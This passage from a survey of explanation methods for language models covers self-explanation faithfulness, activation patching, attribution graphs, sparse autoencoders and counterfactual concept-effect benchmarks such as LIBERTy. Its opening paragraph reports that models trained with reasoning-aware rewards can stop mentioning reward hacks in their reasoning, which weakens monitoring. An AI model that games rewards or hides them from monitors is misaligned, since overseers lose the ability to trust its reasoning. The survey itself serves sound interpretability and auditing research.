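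When scoring takes the reasoning into account, solutions whose reasoning mentions a hack may get lower scores, so leaving out the hack can raise the score. Cheah and colleagues instead based their reward on whether the mention matched a measured influence. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, so the reasoning had become less reliable but was still useful to a monitor.

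### Predicting what the model will do

A faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will answer similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer for a patient whose record differs in one or two features. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

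The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33% of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, explanations from the 18 models provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, which raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

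Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the predictor had improved simply from reading a sensible argument about heart disease, by giving it explanations from other models that had reached the same answer. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't supply.

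About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The predictors in that study were language models, and people seem to benefit much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Such explanations are arguably worse than none for a user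 deciding whether to rely on a model, because they make the user much more confident but barely more accurate.

The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but they could also distract. One participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. Language models given the same kind of task improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the model, but their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for people in such studies. Rationales written after the answer helped the models about as much as chains of thought did.

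### Objections to the tests

*From Plausible to Actionable*, the position paper on self-explanations, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit these explanations, for three reasons. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Trivial edits such as a missing comma can also change the answer, so when a test inserts a word, the word's meaning may have had nothing to do with the change. And models can rely on what they learned in training, so the answer may stay the same even after the evidence an explanation cites is deleted.

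Better experiments can deal with much of this. Repeated runs show how much answers vary by chance, and Cheah and colleagues avoided this variation by always taking the most probable token. Inserting several unrelated words in the same place would show how sensitive the model is to any edit there. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If a rationale cites liver metastases and the answer stays the same after they are deleted from the note, the rationale may be false, or the note may mention them elsewhere, as in the earlier example.

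Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection, that tests based on hints stop working as models improve. If no hint ever changes a model's answer, there are no influential hints for its explanations to mention. Their own test avoids this by using pairs of real records, but it covers only yes/no decisions about short descriptions.

The position paper suggests treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor, who can check the argument against the patient's note without knowing how the model produced it. Checking the argument isn't enough for someone investigating whether the model is biased against older patients, because they need to know what the model relied on.

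## Tracing an output through the model's internal parts

Anyone with access to a model's weights can change its internal activations while it runs and see how this affects the output. This can show how the model got from a prompt to an answer, which neither importance scores for parts of the prompt nor the model's own explanation can establish.

### Copying a value from one run to another

The basic experiment is *activation patching*, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. Suppose a hospital note mentions metastases and the score is the probability of the answer "high risk".

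1. Run the model on the original, or clean, prompt and save its internal values. The score is 0.8.
2. Run it on an altered prompt without the information of interest, for instance with "gallstones" in place of "metastases". The score is 0.1.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one internal value with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The score is now 0.45.

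The normalised effect is the share of the lost score that comes back:

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (0.45 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5

Copying this one value restores half the gap. The value can be the output of a neuron or an attention head, or the whole hidden state at one token. Ahsan and colleagues did a version of this when they inserted values from "The patient is Male" and got only male patients.

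The share of the gap that a patch restores depends on the scale used for the score. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends scales close to the model's raw outputs, because probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide others. In log-odds, the patch above restores 56% of the gap. A patch that raised the score only to 0.2 would restore 14% of the gap in probability but 23% in log-odds.

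The result of patching also depends on its direction. Copying a clean value into the altered run tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer, while copying an altered value into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one. Suppose two internal parts both carry the information about metastases, and either is enough for a score of 0.8. Restoring one part in the altered run brings back the whole score, but corrupting one part in the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both parts, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one lowers the score as much as corrupting both. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts that matter.

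### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of *causal mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of a cause into the share that passes through a mediator and the share that doesn't. Here the cause is the change of prompt and the mediator is an internal part of the model. The last run needed combines the clean prompt with the altered internal value. Its score of 0.6 is invented, like the other scores.

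| Prompt | Internal value from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| altered | altered run | 0.1 |
| altered | clean run | 0.45 |
| clean | altered run | 0.6 |
| clean | clean run | 0.8 |

Starting from the altered prompt, there are three effects:

- The *total effect* is the change in score when both the prompt and the internal value switch to clean: 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.
- The *indirect effect* is the change when only the internal value switches: 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35.
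- The *direct effect* is the change when the prompt switches but the internal value stays as it was: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The normalised effect is the indirect effect divided by the total. The direct and indirect effects here add up to 0.85, more than the total, because the two routes are partly redundant. As in any causal graph, an effect is "direct" only relative to the part being studied, and it may still pass through thousands of others.

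Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in 2020 in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. They measured the total effect by replacing "nurse" with a word of definite gender, such as "man". They measured a neuron's indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". Most of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

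Many researchers now look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that can produce a behaviour without the rest. They can't test every possible circuit in a large model, so they usually estimate each component's effect on the behaviour separately and keep the components with large effects (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

### Turning internal activity into named features

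Patching can show that neuron 692 in layer 14 affects the output, but not what the neuron represents. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a model that sorts news articles by topic. At the layer they chose, the model represents each token by 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns these into 6,144 features, sets all but 8 to zero, and tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers from those 8. In symbols, with x for the original numbers and f for the features,

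f = g(W(x − b) + c)  and  rebuilt x = Vf + b

where g keeps only the strongest features. Training adjusts the weights W and V and the offsets b and c to make the rebuilt numbers as close to x as possible. Because only 8 features can be active, each has to capture a pattern that recurs across many texts.

Training doesn't name the features, so people read the passages on which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. One of Kerrigan and colleagues' features was active on sports statistics, and the model nearly always classed articles in which it was active as sport. But a name is only a guess about what the feature responds to. Some of the five doctoral students who tried the researchers' tool found features with no clear meaning, or couldn't reproduce a feature's activity with their own texts. Naming is just as important when researchers use sparse autoencoders to search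 collections of texts for patterns.

### Linking features into a graph

An *attribution graph* links features from the prompt to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A transcoder predicts the output of these neuron blocks, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features can therefore replace the neurons, which gives a *replacement model* whose parts people can try to name.

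The graph for one prompt contains the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. Each arrow's strength is the activity of its source feature multiplied by a weight. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To make this addition exact, the researchers freeze the attention weights at their values from the real run. They then remove the weakest parts of the graph, which leaves about a tenth of the items and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

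The replacement model copies the original imperfectly. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, although the test excluded prompts that were easy for the original. The researchers therefore add "error nodes" to each graph to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The outputs then match exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the two models may still reach the same output in different ways.

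### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

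The researchers grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. Both the "Texas" features and the capital features activated features that promote "Austin". "Dallas" also had a direct link to "Austin", so the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

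The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones that promote a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. For the most specific test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to identify the features that represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still contained "Dallas", this is strong evidence that the answer depended on an internal representation of the state.

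Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They report that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a pathway inside the model, and it matches real geography because the model learned that geography correctly. A model that had wrongly learned that Dallas is in Oklahoma could show an equally clear route to Oklahoma City, and every intervention could confirm it. Similarly, a model trained on the pneumonia records in Caruana and colleagues' example could go straight from "asthma" to a low risk score without representing intensive care. Patching would then correctly find that intensive care is not a mediator in the model, even though it did lower the risk for patients with asthma in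 the hospital.

### How the choice of replacement changes the result

The interventions are real experiments on the model, but their results depend on what the researcher puts in place of the original value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

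Yavuz then used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a question asking who the main character is, three small models began their answer with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never had this result. However, copying the same 12 neurons' values from an unrelated two-step question changed the models' preference for the right answer about half as much. So a good deal of the effect came from disrupting the right answer, which doesn't require any information about Simba.

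### Backups and missing parts

Removing a part can also understate its role. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on GPT-2 in which researchers disabled the main attention heads for a task, and some other heads that had previously done little took over much of their function. A small drop in performance after a removal may therefore mean that the part was unimportant or that the model had a backup.

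Attribution graphs also have gaps. Because they take the attention weights as given, they can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, although switching a feature off can affect the answer.

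The features may be partly a product of training the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders more than once and compared the results. Of about 32,000 features in one transcoder, only 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of these were near copies of single neurons in the original model. The remaining features often had understandable meanings but matched the model's computation poorly. These were single-layer transcoders, so the figures may differ for cross-layer ones.

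One way to avoid the replacement model's reconstruction errors is to trace the output through the original model's neurons, though people still have to work out what each neuron does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of its preference for the right verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". They also repeated the city, state and capital analysis on the instruction-tuned version of the model and found small groups of neurons for the separate steps.

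### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be how the model produces it. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network that computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found 85 different circuits that each did this perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical steps. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that the evidence is not enough to single out one answer.

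*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a smaller example. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Intervening on single parts of the whole network shows that both are wrong about how it responds. For example, if the input is 1 and we set A to 0, the output stays at 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A would give 0. Only the circuit with both parts passes every such test.

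Trained language models have the same problem. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify who receives something, as in "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each scored 100% with all other connections set to zero. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, roughly chance for two names, although nearly all of the second circuit remained. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or a circuit that works in isolation can fail when the rest of the network is active. Either way, a circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence that the full model relies on it.

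One reply is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text. They used rare tokens to find some circuits and common tokens to find others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The differences seem to come mostly from the search procedure. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

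*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers have to test for each behaviour whether two circuits amount to the same explanation.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more practical reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. If swapping "Texas" for "California" changes the answer to Sacramento, the features affect the answer, however many other circuits exist. But finding one circuit can't show that something plays no role. An auditor who finds a circuit for risk scores that doesn't use the patient's gender can't conclude that the model ignores gender, because another circuit may use it. Lindsey and colleagues accept a similar limit for safety checks. If their method found no problem in a model, that would be only weak evidence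 that the model was safe.

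## Changing one concept in a text and measuring the model's response

An auditor can test whether a hiring model responds to gender by changing the applicant's gender in the text, running the model again and comparing the outputs. This doesn't require finding a circuit for gender in the model. Gender is a *concept*, a property of a text that people can name. A pronoun, a first name or a school can convey it, so deleting one word may not remove it. The auditor also has to decide what else in the application should change with the gender.

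### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defined a measure of such changes for image classifiers, and researchers now use it for text too. The *causal concept effect* of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here X is a text, f(X) is the model's output for it, and E is the average over all texts that could arise. do(C = c′) is an intervention on the concept, like the one on the sprinkler. If the model sorts applicants into "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended", f(X) is a list of three probabilities, and the effect is a list of three changes that add up to zero.

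Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, added a version for a single text x:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

The letter u stands for everything else that went into the text, such as the writer's background, which stays the same. Suppose the model gives a woman's application the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and would have given (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) if she had been a man. The individual effect is the difference, (−0.1, 0, +0.1).

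Comparing the model's average output for existing applications by women and by men would be easier, but it mixes the effect of gender with the effects of whatever else correlates with it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about reward models, which score language models' answers. Suppose the negative texts in a collection have more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will then appear to reward positive sentiment.

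### What else changes with gender

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark that includes invented job applicants. In its causal graph, gender has a single arrow, which leads to education. Education affects the hiring label directly and also through work experience, volunteering and certificates, so gender affects the label only by these routes. The rule for education is

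education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Race and age group are number codes, and gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Take a woman with a race code of 0, an age code of 1 and a noise term of 0.8. Her result is 1.2, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. If we set gender to 1 and keep the rest, the result is 1.6, which rounds to a master's. The higher degree may also bring more years of work experience. The counterfactual text is therefore an application from a man with a master's degree. These rules are assumptions made for a test and say nothing about real applicants.

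An auditor who changes only "woman" to "man" leaves the bachelor's degree in place and so measures the direct effect of the stated gender on the model. This is the right quantity for testing whether the model treats otherwise identical applications differently. The total effect also includes the model's response to the master's degree.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that confounders must stay fixed in both cases. For example, someone who changes an applicant's work experience must keep the age the same, because age influences both experience and other parts of the application.

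### Four ways to estimate the effect

Nobody has the application that the same person would have written as a man, so researchers have to approximate it or work around it.

*Rewriting* uses a language model to edit the text. Gat and colleagues' prompts name the concept to change and the confounders to keep. The edits can be clumsy. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was asked to make a negative film review positive. It changed "worst movie" to "best movie" but kept the reviewer's remark about kindly giving the film a 2 instead of a 1. Rewriting also tends to correct typos and can alter tone or length, and the model being explained may respond to those changes.

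Reber and colleagues correct for unintended changes in a rewrite by rewriting the text a second time. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and 0.5 for clean spelling. A negative review with typos scores 0. Rewriting it as positive also fixes the typos, so the new text scores 1.5, and comparing it with the original overstates the effect of sentiment by 0.5 points. Rewriting the new text back to negative gives a clean negative review, which scores 0.5. The two rewritten texts differ by 1 point, which is the true effect of sentiment.

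This works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score regardless of sentiment. It would fail if positive rewrites were usually longer than negative ones and the reward model gave longer texts higher scores.

In *matching*, the researcher looks for existing texts that have the new value of the concept and are otherwise as similar as possible to the original. The researcher then runs the model on the closest few, averages the outputs and subtracts the original's output. Similarity can mean having the same values for the other concepts or having similar embeddings. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, according to Gat and colleagues, but it requires a collection of comparable texts.

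*Erasure* changes the model's internal numbers instead of the text. A simple version finds the direction v, of length 1, along which hidden states differ most clearly between texts with and without the concept. It then removes that direction from the hidden state h:

h without the concept = h − (h · v)v

The estimated effect is the difference between the model's outputs with and without the removal. LEACE, the version that Toker and colleagues tested, removes all the information about the concept that a linear classifier could use, while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Erasure suits a question such as "What if the patient had not mentioned dizziness?" but not a change from woman to man, because it removes gender without replacing it.

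*Concept attribution* methods also start from a direction for each concept. TCAV measures how fast the output changes as the hidden state moves along that direction, so it has the usual limits of gradient methods. ConceptSHAP gives each concept a Shapley value for its contribution to the model's accuracy. Neither produces a counterfactual output, so their scores are better for ranking concepts than for estimating effect sizes.

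### CEBaB and its restaurant reviews

To test these methods, researchers need to know the true effects. Abraham and colleagues approximated them with 2,299 restaurant reviews, which paid workers edited to change the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. Editing the review to say the lobster was terrible lowers the rating to two stars. The originals and edits totaled 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one.

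Changing the food from bad to good in the text raised a BERT model's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. The same change for service raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars, well above the 0.98-star rise in human ratings.

Most of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested did no better than a simple form of matching, which picked a real review with the desired combination of food, service, ambiance and noise. A year later, Gat and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite the reviews did best on the same benchmark, CEBaB. But the "true" effects in CEBaB depend on how people edit reviews, and a language model can score well by editing them the same way.

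### LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues avoid human editors by inventing the process that produces the texts:

1. A program draws the noise terms and works out each person's characteristics from the rules of a causal graph.
2. GPT-4o writes a text from these characteristics, a persona with some personal details, and a template that fixes the structure.
3. For the counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recalculates everything that depends on it, with the same noise terms.
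4. GPT-4o writes a new text with the same persona and template. It always takes the most probable token, so random word choice adds no differences.

| Dataset | Texts | What the model predicts | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interviews with nurses | no violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | posts to a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
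| CV screening | personal statements | not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

In the disease data the arrows run from the label to the concepts, because the disease causes the symptoms.

The researchers explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 1,500 texts from each dataset, and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o with instructions only. They used another 500 texts per dataset to train the explanation methods or to search for matches.

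*Error distance* measures how far a method's estimate is from the true individual effect. It averages the cosine distance between the two vectors (which compares only their directions), the Euclidean distance between them, and the difference in their lengths. If the true effect is (−0.4, 0, +0.4) and a method estimates (−0.2, 0, +0.2), these three numbers are 0, 0.28 and 0.28, so the error distance is 0.19. If the method instead estimates (+0.2, 0, −0.2), the error distance is 1.04.

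*Order-faithfulness* measures how often a method ranks effects correctly. Suppose more education would raise an applicant's probability of "recommended" by 0.3, and a change of gender would raise it by 0.1. A method gets this comparison right if it gives education the higher number, whatever scale it uses. The score is the share of comparisons the method gets right, so random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. Gat and colleagues proposed the underlying criterion, using the example of a hiring model that might give gender more weight than experience.

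| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, embeddings from a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, same predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, embeddings from the network before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
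| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuned matching was clearly the best method, but it still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Its lead also depended on which model it was explaining. Its embeddings came from a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels, and it did best at explaining the DeBERTa model, with an error of 0.16 and a ranking score of 0.88. For GPT-4o, it scored 0.48 and 0.70. On GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, rewriting had the lowest error of all, 0.43 against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching, though it ranked the effects slightly less well.

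The figures for erasure cover only the disease data and the three trained models. Rewriting averaged 0.59 and 0.47 on the same cases, so the two methods did about equally poorly. The researchers tested ConceptSHAP only on overall rankings of the concepts, where it scored 0.41 for order-faithfulness. Fine-tuned matching scored 0.85 on this test, erasure 0.62 and rewriting 0.61.

### Why rewriting did so much worse

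Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both edit texts by making the smallest change needed, so rewriting came close to the human edits in CEBaB. In LIBERTy, the correct counterfactual follows from rules that the rewriting model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, was not given. The model could not infer, for example, that a particular applicant would have had a master's degree if the applicant had been a man. Matching uses texts from the same invented world, which already reflect its rules.

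This is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't fit all of the results. Rewriting did worst on the disease data (0.67 and 0.36), where five of the seven symptoms affect nothing else in the graph. For a symptom like dizziness, the correct counterfactual changes only that symptom, so a small edit should be enough. Two of the matching methods look for texts in which all the other concepts, including the mediators, are the same or similar. These methods also leave out the effects the change should have on other concepts, yet they did better than rewriting.

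Another possible reason is that GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so incidental details also change. In one published pair, the only intended change was to remove a patient's slight weakness, but the new post also describes trouble keeping up with a niece's and nephew's energy, which the original doesn't mention. A model's response to such details is included in the "true" effect, and an edit that leaves the rest of the post alone can't reproduce it. Averaging over three matched texts may reduce some of this noise. However, people who compared the pairs gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for reading like texts by the same person with one thing changed.

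The choice of prompt also put rewriting at a small disadvantage. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV data and used the one they describe as the best, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, although another prompt in their table scored 0.54 and 0.58. They also edited each text only once, so it is unclear how much Reber and colleagues' second rewrite would help.

Gat and colleagues proved that methods that ignore confounders can rank average effects in the wrong order, whereas explanations from approximate counterfactuals always rank them correctly if the approximations produce the right output on average. LIBERTy's results suggest that fluent rewrites may not meet this condition.

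It is uncertain how far the ranking of methods applies elsewhere. The CVs state race and socioeconomic status outright, which real applicants rarely do, and reviewers could find only 85% of the intended characteristics in them. Matching drew on 500 texts from exactly the right source, and a hospital or employer may have nothing comparable. The newest models in the study, including the one that rewrote the texts, date from 2024. A current model might edit more skilfully, but it would still need to be given the rules of the invented world or infer them from examples.

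### Low sensitivity to race, gender and age

The same counterfactual pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. For each pair, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so an effect of (−0.1, 0, +0.1) counts as 0.2. They then average over the pairs. The last column gives the same measure for the label itself under the rules of the invented world.

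| Dataset and concept | Trained Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, gender | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence, age | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Violence, race | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Violence, department | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| CV, gender | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CV, race | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CV, education | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
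| CV, certificates | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 mostly responded less to race, gender and age than the trained models did. Toker and colleagues suggest that their developers had trained them to avoid bias, which is possible, but the evidence is weak. Llama's response to every concept in the violence data was between 0.21 and 0.23, so it was about as sensitive to gender as to the nurse's department. GPT-4o responded about as little to certificates as to gender when it judged CVs, and in the violence data its response to race was larger than race's effect on the label. Neither model was trained on these datasets, so there was no reason to expect either to reproduce the invented effects.

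A low average also doesn't guarantee fair treatment. The figures measure total effects, so GPT-4o's 0.21 for gender includes its response to any resulting change in education, and an average can be low even if gender made a large difference for a few applicants.

The table compares a concept's effect on the model with its effect in the world the texts describe, which is possible only because the researchers invented that world. The trained Qwen model came close to the true effect of gender on violence but captured little more than half of the effect of education on hiring. With real applications, the last column would be missing, and no one could tell from the model's response alone whether it was close to the true effect or well short of it.

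### When the output is text and varies between runs

The methods above explain models that choose among a few classes. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, study models that write free text, which may differ each time. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative in tone, but some were positive, so a single run with "horrible" removed would be weak evidence of the word's effect.

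Their solution is to have a classifier score each output for the property of interest, such as negative sentiment, and to combine the scores from many runs into one number. This can be an average, or the share of outputs that have the property. A *prompt-counterfactual explanation* is a set of words or sentences whose removal brings this number past a chosen threshold, with no smaller part of the set being enough. The search has three steps:

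1. Run the original prompt several times and check that the number is on the unwanted side of the threshold.
2. Replace each word in turn with underscores and repeat the runs. Every word that is enough by itself is an explanation.
3. Try combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, until there are five explanations or 60 seconds have passed.

For the dog story, removing "horrible" made the average sentiment positive. Many of the stories were still negative, so a user who wanted almost no negative stories would need a stricter threshold and might get a different explanation or none.

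The search is for any change that has the desired result, whereas a causal concept effect is the result of one change chosen in advance. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, did a similar search by having a language model edit texts to reverse a classifier's label. GPT-4 succeeded with 98% of film reviews. Such an edit may alter several concepts at once, so it doesn't show how much each one affects the label.

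In one case study, Goethals and colleagues had two small open models write news stories from headlines. One headline said that RFK Jr. had challenged Trump to a debate after an accusation of being a "Democrat plant". A classifier judged 8 of Llama-3.1-8B's 10 stories to be right-leaning. Masking "RFK" reduced the number to 3, as did masking both "accusation" and "after". For OLMo-2-1B, masking "to" reduced the number of right-leaning stories from 8 to 1. The word "to" has no obvious political content, so the model may have been reacting to the gap in the headline, a familiar problem with deletion.

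Ten runs is also a very small sample. If a model writes right-leaning stories 60% of the time and masking a word makes no difference, there is still a 17% chance that four or fewer of the ten stories will lean right, and the word would then count as an explanation here. A headline has around ten words, so one or two could qualify by chance.

Pooling the explanations gave more convincing results. The researchers listed the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their use in the headlines. They then picked the 100 headlines that used these words most from those they hadn't analysed. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories from these headlines 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4%. Since the edited headlines were complete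 sentences, this is good evidence that the wording affected the model's output.

A second case study, on toxic text, was less conclusive. New prompts built from words in the explanations led to toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from random words in the most toxic prompts. That difference could easily be due to chance, since there were 100 prompts of each kind and results varied a lot between prompts.

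The method takes a lot of computation because every candidate set of words needs its own batch of runs. It also can't explain behaviour that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model's stories lean to the right whatever the headline, no masking will bring the share below the threshold, and the search will find nothing. Goethals and colleagues point out that this suggests the cause lies in the model and not in the wording of the prompt.

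## Word scores summed over a collection of texts

Combining the explanations of many outputs can show what a model generally responds to, as it did for the political headlines. Many researchers combine them for a different purpose, which is to learn about the events that the texts describe. To find out what makes road crashes deadly, for example, they typically proceed as follows:

1. Train a model to predict from each crash report whether someone died.
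2. For each report, score every word by how much it contributed to the prediction, usually with SHAP, LIME or gradients.
3. Average each word's scores over the collection.
4. Read the words with the highest averages as factors in deadly crashes.

The first three steps produce a global explanation of the model. The fourth is a claim about roads and drivers, which needs evidence from another source.

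A word that appears in a single report can reach the top of a list of average scores by luck, so researchers often require a minimum number of uses. SHAP usually measures a prediction against the average prediction, so a word's positive and negative scores tend to cancel out if its absence is scored as well as its presence. Researchers therefore often average the scores' absolute values, but the result no longer shows whether a word raised or lowered the prediction.

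### Crash reports

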